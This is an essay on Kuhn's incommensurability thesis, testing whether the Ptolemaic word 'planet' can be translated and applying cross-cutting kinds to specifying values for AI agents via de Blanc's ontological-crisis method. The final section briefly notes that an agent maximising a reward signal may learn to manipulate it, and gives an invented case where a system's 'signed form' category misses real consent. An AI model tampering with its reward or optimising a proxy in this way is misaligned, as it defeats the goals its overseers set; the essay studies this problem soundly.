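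Suppose, though, that the will had also provided for any planets discovered later. Galileo found four bodies circling Jupiter in 1610, and Herschel found Uranus in 1781. The plain list excludes all five. The phrase that starts from "the Copernican planets" includes too much, because it covers whatever Copernicans add. Galileo and his successors counted Jupiter's moons as planets, so the phrase applied to seven bodies in 1609 and eleven in 1610, although no Ptolemaic astronomer had changed how they used any word.

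The Ptolemaic word "planet" fairly clearly applies to Uranus, which drifts right round the sky in 84 years. John Flamsteed catalogued it as a fixed star in 1690, but he was mistaken, because it was already wandering then. The moons of Jupiter are harder to classify. They are planets if wandering against the stars is enough, since they travel across the sky with Jupiter, but not if a planet must have its own sphere centred on the Earth, as Sacrobosco taught. Before 1610 both tests picked out the same seven bodies, so nobody had to choose between them.

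A translator who wants a rule for new cases therefore has to settle a question that the original speakers left open. The same problem can arise within a single language, as it did in 2006, when astronomers voted on a definition of "planet".

In *Translation Failure Between Theories*, Sankey gives another reason why a list falls short. Speakers who fix a term's reference in several ways use one word because they presume that all these ways pick out a single kind. A list leaves out that presumption even if it gets every reference right. By Sankey's criterion, a theory's language cannot translate a term if speakers of that language could not fix the reference of any expression in the same set of ways.

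Sankey developed this criterion for the chemistry of phlogiston, but it fits the planets rather well. A Ptolemaic astronomer could pick out planets by their motion against the stars or by their circling the Earth, and took both methods to pick out the same bodies. A Copernican agrees that seven bodies move against the stars but thinks that only the Moon circles the Earth, so no Copernican word can pick out the same bodies in both ways. By Sankey's criterion, "planet" is therefore untranslatable, even though the seven bodies it refers to are easy to list.

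### Keeping the expectations

The information missing from the list matters most when people reason from known members of a kind to unknown ones. Suppose a group consists of the members of a choir plus the driver of its bus. If every singer you have met from the choir can read music, the next one probably can too. Those singers also belong to the wider group, but they give you no reason to think that the driver reads music. At least for this purpose, "member of the choir" is projectible, unlike "member of the choir or driver of its bus".

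The same defect appears if the Copernican "planet" is defined in Ptolemaic terms as "the Earth, or any wandering body except the Sun". A Copernican who learns that the Moon and Venus shine by reflected light has some reason to expect the same of the other planets, including the Earth. If the definition replaces the word, the evidence about the Moon and Venus is still true but no longer supports the conclusion about the Earth, because the definition adds the Earth by name, like the driver, without implying that it has anything in common with the rest. So two expressions can apply to exactly the same known bodies and still lead people to different predictions.

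A definition may even supply a rule for new cases and still lose the expectations attached to the original term. Kuhn observed that Aristotle's word for motion covers every change with two end points, including the growth of an oak and the flight of a stone. The English phrase "change with two end points" applies correctly even to the growth of acorns that nobody has planted yet. But English speakers who learn something about the flight of stones will not expect it to hold for the growth of oaks, whereas an Aristotelian thought of both as changes of one kind.

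*Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability* (Wang 2002) uses the same example in a fuller account of Kuhn's reasoning. Aristotelians and Newtonians both call a moving stone a motion, but their expectations of it conflict. Wang adds that they cannot confine the conflict to moving stones, because people naturally extend such expectations to other cases, and concludes that the overlap is unstable. Wang quotes Kuhn's 1993 prediction that either one term would eventually displace the other or the community would split in two.

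There are good reasons not to require translations in general to preserve shared expectations. Kuhn allowed that members of one speech community may attach different expectations to a word if their lexicons have the same structure. If two Ptolemaic astronomers can differ in this way and still speak the same language, a translator need not match all their expectations. To require a translator to match some of them, Kuhn would have to say which expectations are part of the word's meaning.

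Wang answers on his behalf that the strict form of the no-overlap principle applies only to terms that carry laws without exceptions, such as "mass", "force" and "planet". Names of individuals are exempt, and terms with looser expectations fall under the weaker rule about contrast sets. But it is doubtful that "planet" carried any such law, since Martianus Capella held that Mercury and Venus circle the Sun and still called them planets.

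It also matters whether readers of a translation have to share the expectations or only know about them. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, reports an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. He held that Horace's remarks about the Roman gods, translated into the Hebrew of the time, would have come out as false and blasphemous, because Hebrew speakers could only understand such gods as evil spirits whom idolaters mistakenly honoured. A translator could tell these readers that the Romans revered the gods, but could not make them feel that reverence without converting them.

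A Copernican reader is in much the same position. A translator can explain in a footnote that Ptolemaic astronomers expected every planet to circle the Earth. The reader then knows about the expectation but will not rely on it, because they think it is false. That results from accepting Copernicus, and it would be strange to blame the translation for it.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

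Wang thinks Kuhn's critics and defenders are both wrong to focus on translation. On the usual reading of Kuhn, scientists need translation to communicate, and they need a shared taxonomy to translate. Wang rejects the first claim, because people who become fluent in each other's languages can communicate without translating, and readers can fail to understand a translation. Wang also doubts that any notion of translatability is clear enough to explain why Aristotle's physics and Newton's are incommensurable.

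Wang's alternative relies on the idea of a presupposition. If someone says that Anna's sister is a doctor, and Anna has no sister, many people hesitate to call the statement false, because that seems to suggest a sister with some other job. Some philosophers hold that it is neither true nor false, and call this a truth-value gap. Wang finds the same thing between scientific theories, building on Kuhn's late remarks about statements that are not candidates for truth or falsity. The reconstruction runs as follows:

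1. A community's lexicon determines which possible worlds its members can describe, and so which states of affairs are possible facts for them.
2. A sentence has a truth value in their language only if it describes one of these possible facts. It is true if the fact is actual and false if it is not.
3. Some sentences presuppose the lexicon itself. Wang calls them core sentences, and examples are "Element *a* contains more phlogiston than element *b*" and "Planets revolve about the earth".
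4. If a rival language has a lexicon that conflicts with this presupposition, the core sentence describes no possible fact there. It is then neither true nor false in that language.
5. People can argue productively only about sentences that both sides accept as true or false. The rule against contradiction forbids accepting a sentence together with its denial. But if a sentence has no truth value, then the sentence joined to its denial has none either, so the rule does not apply.
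6. When many core sentences of one theory have no truth value in the language of the other, because the taxonomies do not match, communication between the two sides breaks down. This breakdown is incommensurability.

Incommensurability in this sense implies a failure of translation, because if a sentence has no truth value in the second language, no sentence of that language can match the truth value it has in the first. But translation can also fail without incommensurability. If "mass" changes its meaning between Newton and Einstein, a translator may be unable to find an exact equivalent, though the change does not by itself leave a sentence without a truth value. Wang therefore treats many failures of translation as harmless.

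One of Wang's examples comes from relativity. Newtonian physicists assumed that of any two events, either one comes first or they happen together. In relativity, the order depends on the coordinate system whenever the distance between the events is greater than *c*Δ*t*, where *c* is the speed of light and Δ*t* is the time between them. Light takes more than eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. So if a flare erupts on the Sun and a church bell rings on the Earth five minutes later, as measured on Earth, some observers moving fast enough will find that the bell came first. The Newtonian sentence "the flare came before the bell", with no coordinate system specified, has no truth value for a relativist.

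Another example is the claim in traditional Chinese medicine that an excess of yin in the spleen causes pain there. According to Wang, doctors trained in Western medicine could neither affirm nor deny this claim, because they would not understand what it asserted.

These are plausible cases of truth-value gaps, but neither depends on cross-cutting kinds. The physicists disagree about whether there is a single order of events in time. In the medical case, as Wang describes it, the two sets of categories hardly overlap. "Phlogiston" fits the account too, but if there is no phlogiston, the kind has no members to share with any modern kind.

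The account works much less well for "planet", although Wang treats overlap as the main way in which taxonomies fail to match. (Wang's illustration places the Earth among the bodies that belong to both kinds, but the argument needs a shared planet, such as Mars.) A Copernican who hears the sentence "Planets revolve about the Earth" can answer that Mars is one of the bodies in question and revolves about the Sun, which is a reason to call the sentence false. The sentence lacks a truth value only if it presupposes that the seven bodies form a genuine kind and a failed presupposition removes the truth value. The history of astronomy cannot settle that second condition, which philosophers have disputed since 1950, when P. F. Strawson argued against Bertrand Russell's view that such sentences are false.

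The argument also seems to go too far in its third and fourth steps. Wang says that unmatched taxonomies give access to disjoint sets of possible worlds. If no world could be described in both languages, even "Mars is red" could not have a truth value in both. Kuhn was inconsistent about this. He wrote that different lexicons give access to largely overlapping sets of worlds, but eight pages later he wrote that the sets for Newton's and Einstein's lexicons are disjoint. Only a large overlap is compatible with the astronomers' ability to discuss their observations.

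Even a real gap need not prevent communication. If someone mentions Anna's sister, a listener can reply that Anna has no sister, and both then know what they disagree about. Lavoisier could similarly reply that there is no phlogiston. Wang adds that people may understand each other and still fail to communicate effectively, which makes the claim easier to accept but uses "communication" in a narrower sense than usual. The two sides cannot, however, argue within a shared set of assumptions, for example about which of two metals contains more phlogiston.

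### One language with both kinds

Instead of choosing among imperfect translations, a Copernican could adopt the Ptolemaic word, as historians do, and mark it to avoid confusion. The two kinds would then be "old planets" and "new planets". A language with both terms sorts the bodies more finely than either theory did. Mars is both an old and a new planet, the Sun is only an old one, the Earth is only a new one, and the fixed stars are neither. A speaker can combine these four classes to form each of the original kinds, as well as combinations that neither side had a word for.

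Speakers can then state that every old planet circles the Earth and that every new planet circles the Sun. They can accept one claim and reject the other, or reject both. They can report what Ptolemaic astronomers expected and where those expectations failed. It is hard to think of anything either side said about the planets that these speakers could not repeat.

In a 1989 passage that Kindi quotes, Kuhn warned that the added terms should be kept apart, because people who combine two incommensurable lexicons will describe things incoherently wherever either lexicon could apply. He even questioned whether "enriched" was the right word for the result.

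Someone who drops the labels "old" and "new", or who goes on predicting with both terms, risks incoherence. But a speaker can have words for both kinds while believing only one of the two theories, and can say "Mars is an old planet and a new planet" without contradiction.

A need for labels also doesn't prove that translation has failed. A fixed rule converts pounds into kilograms exactly, but people still have to write the unit beside each figure. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software produced figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. Those units also convert exactly, and the error came from using them together without labels. Speakers of the combined language have to keep its two sets of terms separate, and they have to take similar care whenever one word or number can have two meanings.

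Kuhn could still object that this is not translation, because the translator has added a word and his definition requires a translator to leave the language unchanged. The definition is coherent but rather strict. MacIntyre, in the discussion that Kindi draws on, notes that Cicero both translated from Greek and coined new Latin words, including *qualitas*, the source of the English "quality". Under Kuhn's definition, Cicero was not translating when he coined those words.

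### Whether incommensurability is about translation

In his 1969 postscript to *Structure*, Kuhn recommended translation as the remedy when scientists found themselves talking past one another. They were to recognise that they belonged to different language communities and "then become translators". By the late 1980s he was writing that incommensurability equals untranslatability. Kindi traces this reversal and argues that the equation rests on a picture of translation that Kuhn's own philosophy gives us reason to abandon.

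In that picture, a text has a fixed content, and the translator changes the words around it. Many writers before Kuhn thought that science fitted this picture but poetry did not. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset said that scientists in every country write "almost entirely in the same language". Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, looked for general rules for transforming statements about one sort of thing into statements about others while keeping their truth values. On this picture, nobody can translate between two theories that share no fixed content, and Kuhn's critics feared that nobody could compare or discuss them either.

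Kindi follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating a concept as an open-ended practice of using a word. Speakers extend the practice a little each time they apply the word to something new, and a translator extends it into another language. On her view, nothing has to stay the same in translation. She borrows Wittgenstein's comparison with translating a joke, which requires finding a joke that works in the other language. A translator can do this well, but not by following a systematic method. Kindi thinks that incommensurable vocabularies remain incongruous, but that someone fluent in both can solve each translation problem as it arises. She denies that these solutions are compromises, because she thinks there is no perfect translation.

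Kindi's view suits the executors, who have to find out which medals the patron wanted. A list of seven names is all they need for that. The list would be little help to a historian who wants to explain why Sacrobosco gave each planet its own sphere. Asking which of them has the correct translation is pointless unless we say what the translation is for.

Kindi's account deals less well with failed translations. Since translators define the problem they are solving, they could apparently succeed by setting an easy one. Kindi also goes too far in giving up any common element. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers were talking about the same individual bodies, and a translator can carry that over. That is why an executor who strikes a medal of the Earth has made a mistake. Kuhn could accept most of the rest of her account, since both deny that a manual could do the translator's work. They disagree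 about whether what a good bilingual does without a manual counts as translation.

The table gives the results for a Copernican who wants to translate the Ptolemaic word "planet".

| What the translation must do | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define the kind from Copernican kind terms alone | Impossible | Those terms do not separate Mars from the Earth |
| Pick out the same known bodies, with names allowed | Possible | Seven names are enough |
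| Give the same answer for bodies found later | Possible only in part | Uranus is an old planet, but earlier usage left Jupiter's moons undecided |
| Present the members as one kind that all the old tests pick out (Sankey) | Impossible | Copernicans think that the tests pick out different bodies |
| Inform readers of the old expectations | Possible | A footnote can state them |
| Make readers share the old expectations | Impossible for convinced Copernicans | They believe that the expectations are false |
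| Keep each sentence true or false (Wang) | Disputed | Copernicans can call "planets revolve about the earth" false, unless a failed presupposition leaves it without a truth value |
| State every Ptolemaic claim, with new words allowed | Possible | Speakers must label the two senses of "planet" |
| Solve the problem at hand (Kindi) | Possible in many cases | The executors need only the list, while a historian needs more |

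## What the history of science shows

Kuhn arrived at his view by reading old scientific texts that seemed to contain nonsense, not by thinking about the planets, which are an unusually tidy case. Three of these readings, of Aristotle, Alessandro Volta and Max Planck, take up most of his paper "What Are Scientific Revolutions?", written in 1981, and he described them again at the start of his unfinished book. If cross-cutting kinds are what block translation, they should appear in these cases.

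Kuhn thought that historians begin by giving every word its modern sense. This works for most of a text, but a few passages seem absurd. Sometimes the author made a mistake, but more often, Kuhn thought, the historian has misread a small group of related words, and the absurd passages help to identify them.

### Aristotle's motion

In the summer of 1947, while preparing lectures on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics, Kuhn read Aristotle's *Physics* to find out how much mechanics Aristotle had known and how much he had left for Galileo and Newton to discover. According to *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?*, it seemed to Kuhn that Aristotle had known very little and that much of what he said was simply wrong. Kuhn could not understand how such a bad physicist had been taken seriously for so long.

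Kuhn stopped being puzzled when he saw that Aristotle's word for motion covers any change with two end points. Aristotle had written a general theory of how things change their qualities, in which mechanics was at best a special case. He also treated a body's position as one of its qualities. This makes sense of his claim that there can be no void, which sounds like a plain error to a modern reader. If position is a quality, it has to be the position of something, and an empty place is as odd an idea as a colour that isn't the colour of anything. Mladenović, in the *Editor's Introduction*, describes the claim as a tautology within Aristotle's system.

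Aristotle's "motion" differs from Newton's mostly in being broader. Both kinds include falls, throws and walks, but Aristotle's also includes growth and healing. The kinds would cross-cut only if Newton's also contained something that Aristotle's left out. A body coasting forever in a straight line might qualify, since its motion has no end point. But Aristotle also counted the endless circling of the heavens as motion, so Kuhn's phrase can't fully describe the old kind, and the coasting body is weak evidence of cross-cutting. A better example from the same episode is the class of motions that require a force, where the older and Newtonian kinds do cross-cut.

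### Volta's cells

Volta announced the first electric battery in 1800. His diagram shows a pile of discs repeating in the order zinc, silver, wet layer. Modern readers expect the liquid to sit between the two metals of each cell, so to them Volta seems to have grouped the parts wrongly.

Volta treated the pair of metals as the unit of his battery. An early account, quoted in *Explanation of Volta's Battery*, starts with a zinc disc soldered to a copper one. A damp cloth goes on the zinc side, and the next soldered pair goes on top of the cloth, which only conducts the electricity. Volta had some evidence for this view. *Alessandro Volta's Electrophorus* describes how he held a zinc disc and a copper disc by insulating handles, touched them together and separated them, producing a feeble charge without any liquid.

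Critics soon proposed that the electricity comes from a chemical reaction between the zinc and the liquid. On this view, the silver merely conducts.

The two ways of dividing up a battery are easiest to compare in a version that Volta called the crown of cups. *Alessandro Volta's 'Crown of Cups' Battery* explains that each strip of copper soldered to zinc is bent so that its two ends dip into neighbouring cups of liquid. In a row of four cups joined by three strips, Volta would count three units, one for each strip. A chemist today would count two cells, the middle cups, because only these contain both copper and zinc.

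Each of Volta's units, a soldered strip of two metals, shares a piece of metal with a modern cell, which is a cup with two metals in it. No object is both a strip and a cup, so the two kinds share parts but no members, and they do not cross-cut. They are two ways of dividing the same battery into units. A chemist can also describe Volta's unit exactly, as two different metals in contact, and this description applies to any battery built on his plan.

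The chemical theory also did not simply replace the older one. Chang's *Dead or Undead* traces the history of the contact potential, the electrical tension that Volta placed at the junction of two metals. Its critics seemed to have discredited it as the chemical theory gained ground, but it kept coming back, into the twentieth century, and never disappeared entirely. It survived, for example, in the thermocouple, a loop of two metals in which a current flows because the contact potentials at a hot and a cold junction differ.

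### Planck's energy element

In 1900 Planck found a formula for the radiation that a hot body gives off at each frequency. He imagined a large number of resonators, tiny electrical vibrators that exchange energy with the radiation. To count the ways they could share a given amount of energy, he divided the energy into elements of size *hν*, where *ν* is a resonator's frequency and *h* is a constant. In the same work he went on using classical theory, in which a resonator's energy changes smoothly. This is puzzling if, as physics students usually learn, Planck had discovered the quantum and his resonators could have an energy of 0, *hν*, 2*hν* and so on, but nothing in between.

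Kuhn thought that before 1907 Planck used "energy element" for a mental division of a continuous range, much as a census groups people into age bands even though age is continuous. On this reading, a resonator in band *n* could have any energy *E* such that *nhν* ≤ *E* < (*n* + 1)*hν*, whereas on the later view its energy had to be exactly *nhν*.

This is a real conceptual difference, and a reader who misses it will think that Planck contradicted himself. But the kinds don't cross-cut. The earlier theory allowed every energy that the later one allows, so one set lies inside the other. The case is also less secure than the other two, since historians of physics have argued over Kuhn's reading of Planck ever since he published it.

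So none of the three is a clear example of the overlap that the argument of the 1990 address depends on. They do support Kuhn's claim about clusters. Aristotle's "motion" is hard to follow without his ideas of quality and place, and a reader who corrects only their understanding of that word will still be baffled by Aristotle's discussion of the void.

### Mizrahi's two arguments

In "What Are Scientific Revolutions?" Kuhn treated the cases as evidence about scientific revolutions in general. Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, complains that philosophers have spent more effort on the consequences of incommensurability than on the reasons for believing in it. He finds no good deductive or inductive argument for it.

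Mizrahi reconstructs the deductive argument as follows. If rival theories were commensurable, their terms would keep referring to the same things. Terms such as "mass" and "planet" do not, so the theories are incommensurable. Mizrahi objects that a change of reference does not prove incommensurability. "Kid" refers to a young goat in zoology and a child in everyday speech, but nobody thinks that this makes the two incommensurable. Abandoning a term does not prove incommensurability either. Designers of desktop computers used "WIMP" for an interface of windows, icons, menus and pointer. Tablet designers dropped the term, but the same principles of computing govern both machines.

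Mizrahi calls the argument invalid, but the conclusion does follow from the premises as he states them. His examples instead refute the first premise, which Kuhn did not need. Young goats and children have no members in common, so "kid" is merely ambiguous, whereas Kuhn's argument requires kinds that overlap and a principle that forbids the overlap. Mizrahi says little about the principle. He does suggest that "puppy" and "dog" violate it, but this is a poor example because every puppy is a dog.

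A referee for the journal raised a related objection, that Mizrahi had the inference backwards and that a conflict between two theories' concepts is evidence that the reference of their terms has changed. Mizrahi replied that the conflict then needs its own argument, because nobody can observe concepts and a historian has to infer the conflict from something. That demand is fair, and Kuhn would have answered it with the no-overlap principle. The dispute therefore returns to whether that principle is true, and Mizrahi's examples don't bear on that.

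His inductive argument is that even if a few historical episodes show taxonomic incommensurability, it is hasty to conclude that revolutions in general do. He offers one episode as evidence against that conclusion. Galen, a physician of the second century, taught that blood passes from the right side of the heart to the left through pores in the wall between them. Andreas Vesalius reported in 1555 that he had never found any trace of these pores, and Realdus Columbus argued in 1559 that the blood travels by way of the lungs. William Harvey then worked out that blood circulates through the whole body, which requires some link between the arteries and the veins. He could not find one, and in 1648 he denied that anyone could trace any direct junctions, or anastomoses, between them. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi looked at the lungs of frogs through a microscope and saw that the vessels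 were joined.

Mizrahi concludes that these anatomists worked on the same problems for generations, and that they dropped the concept of anastomoses for a while, then added it to the new theory. His account isn't entirely consistent, since he says both that the pores were Galen's only connection between the two systems and that Galen's theory required anastomoses. In a footnote he gives a second example, the change from Alfred Wegener's continental drift to plate tectonics.

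He rightly says that such episodes do not refute Kuhn. An episode in which no kinds conflict shows that failures of translation are less common than Kuhn's early readers supposed, but it does not count against his later, local claim. Refuting that claim would require a case where kinds cut across each other and people still translated between the theories.

Mizrahi expects a retreat of this sort and objects to it. He argues that if only some revolutions involve incommensurability, the thesis neither explains nor predicts anything, and is about as useful as the observation that some discoveries turn out to be frauds. This seems too harsh, because a rare disease still explains the symptoms of the people who have it. But defenders of the narrower thesis need a way to tell in advance which theories it applies to, and the three cases Kuhn chose don't help much with that.

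Mizrahi also doubts that the famous pairs of theories were rivals. Newton was arguing against Descartes rather than Aristotle, whose physics working scientists had already abandoned. Mizrahi holds that the Copernican system's competitor was Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. This fits the seventeenth century better than it fits Copernicus, who died before Brahe was born. Still, it suggests that an apparent leap between distant systems may have been several shorter steps.

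### A bird with the wrong feet

The philosophers of science Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen have tried to give Kuhn's later account a basis in psychology. They represent a concept as a frame, an idea from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. A frame for "bird" lists attributes, such as the beak and the foot, the values each can take, and which values people expect to find together. Bird (2012) describes and then criticises their work in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* One of their examples concerns the screamer, a South American bird.

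| | Beak | Foot |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird | round | webbed |
| Land bird | pointed | clawed |
| Screamer | pointed | webbed |

Beak shape (round or pointed) and foot type (webbed or clawed) allow four combinations. The old scheme had classes for only two of them, because naturalists expected round beaks to go with webbed feet and pointed beaks with claws. The screamer's feet put it among the water birds and its beak among the land birds, but under the no-overlap principle it could not be both. On Andersen, Barker and Chen's account, naturalists resolved the problem by considering more attributes, including the plumage and the tarsus (a leg bone). They then divided birds into three new classes, Natatores, Grallatores and Gallinae (roughly swimmers, waders and fowl).

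A new attribute can have such large effects because it changes which birds count as alike. Suppose a naturalist knows two water birds and two land birds, and one of each has speckled plumage. Sorting them by plumage puts one water bird and one land bird in each new class, so each new class cross-cuts both old ones. Andersen, Barker and Chen use the word "revolution" only for changes like this, which move familiar things into groups that the old scheme ruled out, so adding a new branch to the old scheme would not count.

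The frames show clearly how a taxonomy can break down, and they model Kuhn's platypus rather well, but they don't show that anyone loses the ability to translate. The naturalists added attributes and kept the old ones, so they could still render "water bird" as "bird with a round beak and webbed feet". Unlike a list of planets, this phrase covers birds that nobody has yet found. It leaves out the expectation that the two features always go together, but the screamer had already disproved that. Andersen, Barker and Chen agree that incommensurability need not mean a failure to communicate.

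Kuukkanen (2006), in *Meaning Change in the Context of Thomas S. Kuhn’s Philosophy*, finds a good deal of psychological evidence that people store information in connected structures such as frames, as Kuhn had guessed. He finds no similar support for Kuhn's theory of how people learn concepts, which in any case applies mainly to concepts of visible things.

### Revolutions without new kinds

Bird accepts that frames may explain some revolutions. He rejects the larger claim, that a change of taxonomy is what makes a change revolutionary, and he has plenty of counterexamples. James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA transformed biology and led to new categories, but it did not require biologists to break up the old ones. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes about 90 per cent of stomach ulcers, which doctors had blamed on excess acid and stress.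 Doctors then moved ulcers from one existing class of disease to another. Harvey overturned Galen's account of the heart partly by arithmetic. He estimated how much blood the heart pumps in a day, about 250 kilograms in Bird's figure, and the liver could not possibly make that much. (Since Mizrahi's main example is part of the same story, the two critics' evidence is less independent than it looks.)

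The ulcer case is particularly useful because it had the features that people associate with incommensurability. Marshall's wife overheard specialists at a conference asking how the organisers could have put such rubbish on the programme. Yet they understood his claim, because they used every word in "Bacteria cause ulcers" the same way he did.

Bird himself attributes such reactions to habit. Scientists train by working through model problems until certain inferences become automatic. An Aristotelian who hears that a body is moving infers that something is moving it, while a Newtonian looks for a cause only if the motion changes. A reader without the author's habits will find the text full of gaps, even if every word is familiar. Bird suggests that something like this happened to Kuhn in 1947. He admits that the proposal needs more evidence, but if it is right, the feeling that a great scientist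 is writing nonsense doesn't show that the text can't be translated.

Bird may go too far when he doubts that this shift in physics was a change of taxonomy, because Newtonians did reclassify motions when they changed which ones require a force. Kuhn's description and Bird's could both be true if the new classes sum up the new habits. Bird reasonably objects that redescribing the shift as a change of concepts would not explain why Aristotelians found Galileo so hard to follow. Andersen, Barker and Chen also hold that every belief about a kind is part of its frame. If so, any change of belief about a kind is a change of concept, and the claim that revolutions change concepts becomes almost empty.

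The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) notes that philosophers still disagree about what a revolution in Kuhn's strict sense would be and whether any has occurred.

### What Kuhn wanted from history

Kuhn explained each of his three cases in modern prose, and the key correction in each takes about a sentence: Aristotle's motion is any change with two end points, Volta's unit is the pair of metals, and Planck's element is a division made for counting. Kuhn would have said that such sentences teach part of an old lexicon rather than translate it. Still, readers with no training in Greek physics or the history of electricity can follow them and then see why passages that looked foolish were sensible.

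Kuhn's way of choosing passages also limits what he could infer from them. He advised students to look first for the apparent absurdities in an important thinker's work and then ask how a sensible person could have written them. This is excellent advice for reading Aristotle, but it yields a biased sample of evidence about science because it leads the historian to the passages where old and new concepts differ most.

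The scientists involved seem to have had less trouble. Volta's critics could point to the same pile and say which part they thought produced the current. Planck, if Kuhn read him correctly, changed from one concept to the other in the middle of his career.

In his last years Kuhn might have accepted much of this. Mladenović reports in the *Editor's Introduction* that Kuhn took great pains to reject the idea that his view of science was an empirical theory with historical cases as its data. He wanted history to give philosophers a perspective, which they acquire by trying to make sense of past scientists on their own terms. This partly answers Mizrahi, who treats the cases as a sample from which Kuhn generalised. It also means that the cases can only suggest that cross-cutting kinds block translation, and Kuhn would have to establish this by the arguments about lexicons and overlap.

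Kuhn also changed his mind about histories that pick out the precursors of modern science and the obstacles to it. He had attacked them for most of his career, but he came to think that philosophers need them alongside his own kind, because people can see that science has made progress only by looking back from the present. A historian who writes this way has to say in modern terms what Volta got right about metals in contact and what he got wrong about the liquid.

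## What cross-cutting kinds would mean for giving an AI human values

The executors of the patron's will must act on his word for a kind without being able to ask him what he meant by it, whereas Volta's critics only had to explain a battery. An AI system is in a similar position to the executors when people tell it what they want and leave it to choose the means.

People state their values using human kinds, such as "person", "consent" and "harm". A system that plans ahead compares actions by their likely results, which it predicts with its own world model, the categories and relations it uses to represent the world. If those categories cut across ours, the system cannot apply a rule like "never operate without consent" until someone has connected the word "consent" to something in the model.

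There are good reasons to expect capable systems to have world models, rather than only having learned which responses earn approval. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, show only that a rational agent behaves as if it had a world model, and one can assign a world model even to an agent that acts at random. *General agents contain world models* (2025) aims to go further and recover the real workings of an environment from an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. It also cites a proof that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. But these results concern what a system can predict, and two systems could predict the same events while sorting them into different kinds.

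### Carrying a goal from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) contains the first formal treatment of the problem. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the model in which its programmers defined its goal. Suppose they gave it a classical model of physics and told it to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer work out which states of the room are desirable.

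De Blanc considered defining the goal by the agent's sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, maximising the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejected this approach because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

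De Blanc's own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model changes state, and the agent observes something. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has an old model *O*₀, a new model *O*₁, and a utility function *U* that assigns a number to each state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, which may match one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The new utility function is then *U*∘φ, which gives each new state the probability-weighted average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

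To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He then requires each model to be able to simulate the other. An agent should be able to start in the new model, translate its state into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get nearly the answer that the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. He measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the two maps that minimise the total:

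Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

(The observation terms here follow his explanation, because the printed formula has an extra factor that does not fit the sizes of the matrices.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's first model of the corridor has four cells. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. His program started from random maps between the two models and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end in the old model, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle cell with each of the old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every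 other cell had a value of 0, as it should.

The same map works less well for other goals. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the middle cell of the new corridor would have a value of 0.503. An agent could have reason to stop there if the second cell was hard to reach, even though nobody had wanted the agent in the middle.

De Blanc acknowledged that his method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Much of its success in the corridor depends on this, because in both models the right end is the cell where moving right changes nothing. People and AI systems do not share sensors and motors, so someone translating human values into a system's model has fewer shared reference points to work from.

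Without such fixed points, a map between two models can preserve the structure of both and still be wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example of a structure-preserving translation between "English" and "Latin" concepts of zero and one that pairs concepts with opposite meanings. Choosing the right translation therefore requires something besides structure. One way is to probe the model for the closest match to each human concept and relabel its concepts accordingly.

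More recent work tries to identify where translation fails. A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), had argued that carrying goals between ontologies is many problems of varying difficulty, and that a large group of them comes from changes in how finely a model divides the world. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes incommensurability as a map between two subjects' representations that works only in part, which lets one ask which parts work. *Language Unalignability* (2026) defines failure as a matter of degree. It sets two conditions for a map between concepts in two languages and measures each violation relative to a set tolerance. The concepts are unalignable if even the best possible map exceeds at least one tolerance. One cause is that the target language lacks a distinction the source language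 makes. For example, if the source language marks respect for the listener in its grammar, any map into a language without such forms merges expressions that speakers of the source language keep apart.

This fits Kuhn's later view that translation fails locally and for identifiable reasons. But knowing why translation fails isn't enough to specify a goal, because the agent still has to assign some value to the merged cases.

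### An invented example with a hundred cases

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to choose among a hundred plans for preparing patients for surgery. The staff call a plan good if it leads to the patient's real consent, and fifty are good. The system's world model has no category for consent and sorts the plans by whether they end with a signed form.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
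| Signed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unsigned | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The patient doesn't understand the form in ten of the signed plans, and understands and agrees aloud in ten of the unsigned ones. "Good" and "signed" therefore cut across each other, and nobody can define "good" by combining the system's two classes.

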